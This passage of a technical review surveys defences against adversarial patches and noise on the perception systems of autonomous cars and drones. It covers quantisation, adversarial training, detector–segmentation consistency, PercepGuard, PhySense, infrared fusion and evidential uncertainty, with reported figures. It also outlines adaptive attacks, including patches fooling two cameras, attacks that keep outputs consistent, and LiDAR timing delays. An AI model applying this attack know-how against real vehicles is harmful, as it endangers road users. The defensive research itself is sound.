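Quantisation rounds a model's numbers to lower precision, which might disrupt a carefully optimised patch. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) tested this in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* by making patches on 32-bit image classifiers and using them against quantised versions.

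The effect of 8-bit quantization depended heavily on the model and the attack. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of a LAVAN patch against ResNet-56 fell only from 86.43% to 84.03%. The success rate of a patch made with Brown and colleagues' method fell from 95.79% to 41.78% against VGG-16. On ImageNet, LAVAN's success rate against the transformer DeiT-B fell from 93.63% to 64.76%.

Many patches still worked against models quantised to 2 bits. Guesmi and colleagues report success rates above 70%, but some of their results are lower. On ImageNet, a LAVAN patch succeeded 56.31% of the time against a 2-bit ResNet-34, compared with 99.31% at 32 bits. Quantisation weakened such patches, but not enough to serve as a defence.

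The drop also measures only how well a patch transfers from the 32-bit model. An attacker who buys the product and extracts its quantised model could optimise the patch on that model and might regain much of the lost effect.

### Adversarial training after quantisation

Guesmi and colleagues found that quantisation reduced the benefit of adversarial training less than Savva and colleagues had warned, at least against familiar patches. The table shows the success rate of an 8-by-8-pixel LAVAN patch, first at the precision used in training and then at a 4-bit setting not used in training.

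| Model | Familiar patch | Unfamiliar 4-bit patch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 32-bit | 88.17% | 89.92% |
| Ordinary training, quantised afterwards | 85.24% | 86.78% |
| Training on patches, 32-bit | 40.39% | 62.10% |
| Training on patches, quantised during training | 40.56% | 71.42% |
| Training on patches, quantised afterwards | 45.44% | 75.16% |

Quantising the finished model raised the familiar patch's success rate by 5 percentage points and the unfamiliar patch's by 13 points. Switching from the familiar patch to the unfamiliar one raised the success rate by 22 points even on the 32-bit model. Poor generalisation to unfamiliar patches therefore reduced protection more than quantisation did in this test, and together they removed most of it.

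For faint noise, the same study shows that lower accuracy under attack doesn't always mean a loss of robustness. Quantising a finished, adversarially trained model lowered its accuracy under a PGD attack from 74.53% to 62.85%, and its accuracy on clean images from 78.25% to 65.29%. The attack reduced the quantised model's accuracy no more than the original's, so most of the fall under attack came from the general loss of accuracy.

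An ordinary model trained with simulated quantisation appeared far more robust to the same attack, with 52.64% accuracy compared with 3.21% at 32 bits. Guesmi and colleagues attribute the difference to low precision distorting the gradients. This is probably another case of gradient masking, so a stronger attack might remove much of the apparent benefit.

The team's training method, QADT-R, generates patches inside quantised models and switches between precisions during training so that the model doesn't adapt to only one. According to the paper, it lowers attack success by up to 25% compared with earlier defences and reduces clean accuracy by less than 2%. It also adds random disturbances to the gradients to hinder attackers, so part of the improvement may come from making the attacker's optimisation harder. Checking this would require an attack that works around the disturbances.

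### Pruning

Pruning removes parameters or whole channels that contribute little to a model's normal accuracy. Savva and colleagues include pruning in their warning about compression, but they don't measure its effect on robustness to patches. Pruning might make a model more robust by removing a channel that a patch exploits, or less robust by removing one that helps the model recognise a partly covered pedestrian.

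Compression can also affect recovery methods that use the victim model's feature maps, because rounding or removing parameters changes those maps. EdgeShield compares a map's highest value with a fixed threshold, and Saliuitl's attack check was trained on the maps of a particular model. After compressing the model, a developer would have to recalibrate either check and measure the recovery rate and lost prediction rate again.

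## Tests of cross-checks between tasks, frames and sensors

Comparing outputs that a machine already produces usually takes less computation than repairing an image. A car may detect objects, outline them pixel by pixel, track them over time and measure their distance with LiDAR. A patch optimised to fool the detector may leave the other outputs correct, so that they disagree with the detector's output. This disagreement reveals an error, but recovery also requires knowing which output is correct.

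### Detection against segmentation

Pikoulis and colleagues compare the output of an object detector with that of a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel. For each box the detector draws, their software finds the most common class among the pixels inside it. The box counts as consistent if this class matches the detector's. The software then combines the results for all boxes into one score for the image.

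The team attacked images with faint noise of several strengths, generated in one step or many. It optimised the noise against one task, then ran both tasks on the attacked image. Scores often fell significantly, even when mAP stayed fairly high. The team gives no figures for this experiment and leaves for future work any attack that tries to keep the two outputs in agreement.

The measure checks only the boxes that the detector reports, so it can miss a patch that hides a pedestrian. There is no box to check for that person, and the score can stay perfect even though the segmentation model has marked them.

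Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, count the objects that either model reports. Let N_det and N_seg be the number of objects from each model, and M the number on which they agree about both class and position. Their score is the harmonic mean of M/N_det and M/N_seg, which simplifies to

C = 2M / (N_det + N_seg)

Suppose the segmentation model finds ten people and a patch hides one of them from the detector. M is then 9 and the score C is 18/19, or about 0.95. One pair of models averaged only 0.91 on clean images, because the models disagree about some objects even without an attack. A threshold on the whole image's score would therefore probably miss a single hidden pedestrian in a crowd. An alarm for every unmatched object would catch the attack, but ordinary disagreements would also trigger it.

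The team at the chipmaker Qualcomm tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images with noise spread over the whole image. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random clean image scores higher than a random attacked one, was above 85% for every pair and 99.9% for the best.

The pairs of models that were best at revealing attacks had similar designs. Noise made for one model also fooled the other, but the two models then output different false objects. In one such pair, noise aimed at the detector lowered its mAP from 30.2 to 0.18 and the segmentation model's from 19.8 to 1.5. This pair reveals attacks reliably but leaves almost no correct output to use. When the noise targeted Mask2Former, a segmentation model with a different design, the same detector still scored 24.7. Choosing a pair only for how well it reveals attacks may therefore make recovery harder.

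Chen and colleagues also optimised noise to fool both models while making their outputs agree. The average score rose to 0.52, compared with 0.10 for noise aimed at the detector alone, and both models' mAP stayed below 3. The AUC was still 0.95 when the attack gave agreement the most weight. The team thinks its attack could be improved, so this may not be the worst case.

In a road test, a car approached a printed stop sign optimised to fool the detector. The detector failed at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found the sign, and the check raised an alarm in real time. The car logged the alarm but didn't pass it to the driving software. In a separate speed test, the two models together ran at 20 frames per second, so the check would add a substantial computing load to a machine that doesn't already use segmentation.

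### Movement that doesn't fit the class

A car that an attacker has made look like a person to the detector still moves like a car. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, uses this to detect altering attacks. Their system, PercepGuard, predicts an object's class from the boxes that a tracker has linked into a track, without using the image. If the prediction differs from the detector's class, it raises an alarm.

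Each box b_i consists of a position, a height and a width. A recurrent neural network combines it with a summary g of the earlier boxes:

g_i = R(b_i, g_{i−1})

A final layer turns the latest summary into a class. The network learns its rules from ordinary traffic. For example, it learns that people's bounding boxes are tall and narrow, and that people rarely stay in the middle of the picture while the car carrying the camera drives at 40 mph.

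PercepGuard detected more than 99% of patch attacks that were not designed to evade it, and raised a false alarm on 5% of unattacked objects in real driving videos. If the errors are independent, a car tracking 20 objects on a busy street has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

The network needs about five frames to decide. Man and colleagues convert this to 0.17 seconds for a camera at 30 frames per second, but their videos had five frames per second, so the five frames spanned 0.8 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres. At a higher frame rate, objects move less between frames, so the network might need more frames to detect the same movement.

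PercepGuard's detection rate fell to 86% against patches that were also optimised to fool it. The rate was 99% when the network also received the car's own speed and the object's relative velocity. The 86% was measured on real videos and the 99% in a simulator, so the extra information may not account for the whole difference.

Man and colleagues also drove behind a vehicle that carried a screen, or projected patterns onto it. They detected 43 of the 45 attacks. In the two they missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

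### Correcting the class

*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tries to both detect an attack and restore the correct class. It estimates each object's size in three dimensions, its surface texture and its behaviour, such as turning or changing lanes. It also looks for interactions between objects. For example, if two objects are about to reach the same point, one will usually give way, and a driver following a mislabelled car still keeps a distance from it. PhySense then chooses the combination of classes that best fits this evidence across the scene.

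On three sets of driving scenes, PhySense detected at least 99.6% of the wrong classes and corrected at least 98%. Its false positive rate was about 5% on two of the sets and zero on the third. Many of the errors confused cars with trucks, which would rarely change how a car should drive. For one test, the paper reports both a false negative rate of 5.57% and a correction rate of 98.15%, which are hard to reconcile.

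Size contributed most. Without it, the share of corrected classes fell from 98.3% to 70.2%, whereas removing texture, behaviour or interactions left it between 83% and 89%. A printed patch can't change a car's actual size, but it may disturb the box the software uses to estimate that size.

PhySense took 37 milliseconds on average on a computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card. This is slightly longer than the interval between frames at 30 frames per second, but the software can process several frames at once. An onboard computer would probably take longer. The team also recorded 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3 and got similar results. They ran their own detector on the recordings, so the test doesn't show whether the attacks would have fooled Tesla's software.

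Yu and colleagues also tested PercepGuard and measured a false positive rate of 23.3%, far above the 5% reported in its own paper. They found that attacks often fail in some frames, which leaves gaps in a track and makes the object seem to jump. PercepGuard then mistook some cyclists for vehicles. The difference between the two rates suggests that a false positive rate measured on one set of videos is a poor guide to the rate on another.

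Yu and colleagues attacked PhySense itself using a gradient-free search. Of the patterns designed to disrupt its texture and behaviour analysis, 12% got past it at least once, compared with 7% of those optimised on its final output. They attribute the lower rate partly to the time each trial took, and acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could do better.

Newer work checks other kinds of consistency. *VOGUES* follows the components of an object over time and reports a detection rate of 96.78% with 3.29% false alarms. *AD²* (2026) trains a network to detect contradictions between cameras with overlapping views and between successive moments.

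### Hiding attacks and consistent attacks

PercepGuard and PhySense can only check objects that have been detected. If a patch hides a pedestrian from the first frame onward, there is no track and no class to correct. Both systems would also have trouble with a stop sign misclassified as a speed-limit sign, because the two signs move through the picture in the same way and are about the same size.

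A tracker can help if the detector has already found the object. In *AdvSerial*, hiding attacks on pedestrian detectors also defeated the tracker ByteTrack 89.46% of the time, but QdTrack only 29.23%. ByteTrack depends on the detector's boxes, while QdTrack also compares what objects look like across frames, which partly makes up for missing boxes.

Requiring several frames to agree is a weaker check because a patch may cause the same error in all of them. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports that patches caused errors lasting 6.2 to 7.8 frames on average in vision-language driving models. A rule that accepts an output after three to five matching frames would accept many of these errors.

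Attackers can also design attacks to pass consistency checks. Xie and colleagues optimised their umbrellas so that the false target would change smoothly as the drone approached, to get past checks on position and movement. The attack is meant to make the tracker register a person moving away, which is a physically possible movement.

### Infrared as a fallback

An infrared camera records heat, so a pattern of coloured ink may have little effect on it. GuardAI tested this kind of fallback on DroneVehicle, a set of paired colour and infrared images taken by drones. A YOLOv10 detector processed each image, and a simple rule merged the boxes. If a colour box and an infrared box have an IoU above 0.5, the infrared box replaces the colour one. Otherwise the software keeps both. (One passage by Pikoulis and colleagues gives the colour box priority, but a later passage and the project's conference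 paper favour infrared.)

If the colour detector misses a car entirely, the infrared box overlaps no colour box and stays in the list. The rule can therefore undo a hiding attack on the colour camera, provided the infrared detector finds the car. It can also undo an altering attack, because the software uses the infrared label when the boxes overlap. It does not stop an appearing attack, because the software keeps a false colour box that overlaps no infrared box.

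Savva and colleagues report the following mAP scores:

| Images | Colour only | Colour and infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 39.87% | 53.31% |
| With Gaussian noise | 16.23% | 20.89% |

Adding an infrared camera to the colour camera raised the detection score both with and without the noise, but it did not reduce the share of performance lost to the noise. Colour alone kept 41% of its clean score, and the combination kept 39%.

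Gaussian noise also differs from a patch because it changes every pixel at random, imitating a failing sensor. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well infrared would compensate for a patch on a car roof.

Pikoulis and colleagues give a second set of results under noise, with different scores. They don't explain the difference, but their figures include infrared on its own:

| Detector input | Precision | Recall | mAP |
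|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 60.19% | 59.83% | 20.34% |
| Infrared | 66.47% | 91.15% | 27.45% |
| Both | 51.78% | 93.27% | 28.38% |

Most of the improvement came from the infrared camera. For every 100 real objects, infrared alone found about 91 and reported 46 false boxes. Adding the colour boxes found two more objects but raised the false boxes to 87. Some of these are probably duplicates, because two boxes on the same car with an IoU of 0.4 both stay in the list. When the colour image is badly damaged, ignoring it might work better than merging it, but the software would first have to recognise the damage, and the project plans to add an attack check to do this.

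### Attacks on two sensors at once

GuardAI also tested a patch designed to fool both cameras. An optimisation program searched for a patch shape, scoring each candidate by its success rate on whichever camera it fooled less often:

r_attack = min(r_infrared, r_visible)

A shape that fools only one camera therefore gets a low score. The finished patches suppressed detection in colour, in infrared and in the merged output. Detection fell less in infrared than in colour, but Pikoulis and colleagues conclude that merging boxes by overlap isn't a sufficient defence against such attacks. They publish no detection scores for this experiment. Attackers can also target infrared alone, as the infrared patches in the APEX tests did.

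A single object can also mislead both a camera and a LiDAR. Yu and colleagues cite an attack that changes the shape of a traffic cone to make it invisible to the two sensors. The altered shape affects the laser points as well as the picture, so both sensors can produce the same error.

PercepGuard's simulator tests measure how much each extra sensor helps an attacker who knows the defence and can alter the sensors' data in perfect sync.

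| Sensors under the attacker's control | Attacks detected | Objects misclassified without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.35% | 0.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 97.88% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.26% | 13.33% |
| All three | 72.74% | 24.76% |

Controlling the speed sensor helped the attacker much more than controlling the LiDAR. The LiDAR supplied only the relative velocity, which the network can partly infer from the changing size of a bounding box. It has no similar way to infer the car's own speed from the image. The speed sensor is also harder to attack from outside, because an attacker would have to get within a few centimetres of it.

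Some attacks make sensors contradict each other without falsifying any measurement. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes DejaVu, which delays data on the vehicle's internal network. Delaying the LiDAR data by a single frame can lower the mAP for cars by up to 88.5%. A check that compares sensors may detect the mismatch, but choosing the "better" sensor doesn't correct the timing. Unlike a printed patch, this attack requires access to the vehicle's network.

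### Uncertainty as a reason to abstain

A model can also signal that its own output is unreliable. An ordinary classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, so it may give 95% to "car" for an image unlike anything in its training set. Evidential deep learning (EDL) also estimates how much evidence the model has for any answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) explains that EDL does this in a single run of the model.

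For each of K classes the model outputs an amount of evidence e_k, which can't be negative. The method then calculates

α_k = e_k + 1, S = Σ α_k, u = K / S

where α_k/S is the probability of class k and u is the uncertainty. Suppose the classes are car, pedestrian and cyclist, and the model finds 27 units of evidence for "car" and none for the others. S is then 30, the probability of "car" is 28/30, or 93%, and the uncertainty is 0.1.

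An attack can create strong false evidence, which makes the model both wrong and confident. GuardAI's conflict-aware version, C-EDL, tests whether the evidence is stable. It makes several altered copies of the image that should still have the same class, and runs the unchanged model on each. It then measures two kinds of conflict. The first is how much the support for each class varies between copies:

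C_intra = (1/K) Σ_k σ(α_k) / μ(α_k)

Here σ is the standard deviation over the copies and μ the average. If α for "car" is 28 in all three copies, the class adds nothing to the sum. If it is 50, 6 and 28, the average is the same but the ratio is 0.64. The other measure, C_inter, is high when a single copy gives strong support to two competing classes. C-EDL combines them as

C = C_inter + C_intra − C_inter · C_intra − λ(C_inter − C_intra)²

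where the last term, with weight λ, lowers the result if the two differ.

Finally, C-EDL multiplies every α_k by a factor that shrinks exponentially as C rises. With a factor of 0.2, S in the first example falls from 30 to 6. The probability of "car" stays at 93%, but the uncertainty rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The system abstains if the uncertainty exceeds a chosen threshold. Because the scaling does not change the class probabilities, C-EDL makes the system less likely to act on a wrong class but never corrects it.

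Pikoulis and colleagues measure coverage, the share of images on which the system doesn't abstain. On attacked images of handwritten digits, coverage with standard EDL rose above 60–70% as the PGD noise got stronger, but coverage with the main version of C-EDL stayed below 20%. Savva and colleagues report that C-EDL cut coverage of attacked images by up to about 90% across several datasets and attacks.

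Low coverage isn't always good, because abstaining also discards attacked images that the model would have classified correctly. A method may also reject too many clean images. GUIDE, another uncertainty method from the project, accepted at most 5% of attacked images but only about 87% of clean ones. At 30 frames per second, rejecting the other 13% would mean about 14,000 abstentions an hour.

The results may also not carry over to driving. A digit fills its image and belongs to one of ten classes, while a detector has to find many objects without knowing how many there are. If a patch hides a pedestrian from the detector completely, the detector makes no prediction whose uncertainty could rise. An attacker who knows C-EDL could also optimise a pattern over the altered copies, as patch makers already do over viewing angles. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025)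 notes that recent studies question whether EDL captures a model's lack of knowledge at all.

### What the machine does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the machine can then respond safely. *AEGIS* (2026), an evidential method for detecting attacks, suggests sending uncertain inputs to a person for review. That suits a surveillance drone whose classification of a building is uncertain, but a car can't wait for a reviewer when a pedestrian may be ahead.

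When an attack affects one sensor, the best response is to use another that it hasn't affected. GuardAI tested this for false GPS positions, which it replaces with positions found by matching the camera's view to a satellite image. The test added errors of up to 10 metres to a drone's recorded positions. In three examples, matching reduced the error from 7.47 to 5.56 metres, from 7.25 to 0.86 and from 8.73 to 3.27.

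On road images, Savva and colleagues report that matching removed over 66% of an 8-metre error, 50% of a 10-metre error and only about 20% of a 15-metre error. An attacker could therefore leave more error uncorrected by shifting the GPS position further. The software also uses the GPS position to choose the satellite image, so a large enough shift would make it choose an image of the wrong place. The experiments corrected position estimates but did not use them to steer a vehicle.

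If no other sensor can help, the machine can keep using the last trusted estimate for a short time. If that estimate has a cyclist moving at constant speed but the cyclist brakes at 2 m/s², the predicted position is wrong by 0.25 metres after half a second, 1 metre after one second and 4 metres after two. Holding the estimate for a few frames is reasonable, but a patch can stay in view for much longer. Commercial cars can keep a stop sign in memory for a minute because the sign doesn't move. The method also needs a correct estimate from before the attack, so it can't recover an object that was hidden from the start.

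The remaining option is to slow down or stop. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* suggests slowing, keeping a larger distance or reducing the vehicle's autonomy when confidence is low. The tests of task and movement checks did not include this step. Chen and colleagues only logged their alarm, and Man and colleagues left planning and control out of their study. Yu and colleagues did drive a simulated car with PhySense running, and its path shifted by less than 3 centimetres on average. This shows that the software's delay was harmless, but it does not show that the car could recover from an attack.

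A false alarm can cause an accident. Man and colleagues warn that a car might stop on a motorway because it mistakes the car in front for a person, and an unnecessary emergency stop after an alarm would be just as dangerous. An attacker could trigger the alarm on purpose.

The danger depends on how hard the car brakes. Suppose it brakes at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h, and the driver behind, travelling at the same speed, reacts after 1.5 seconds and also brakes at 6 m/s². That driver needs a gap of 21 metres to avoid a collision. If the first car slows at only 2 m/s², a gap of about 3.5 metres is enough. After two seconds of this gentler braking, the car is travelling at 36 km/h and could make an emergency stop in 8 metres instead of 16. But it covers 24 metres in those two seconds, so the gentler response is safe only if whatever caused the alarm is far enough ahead.
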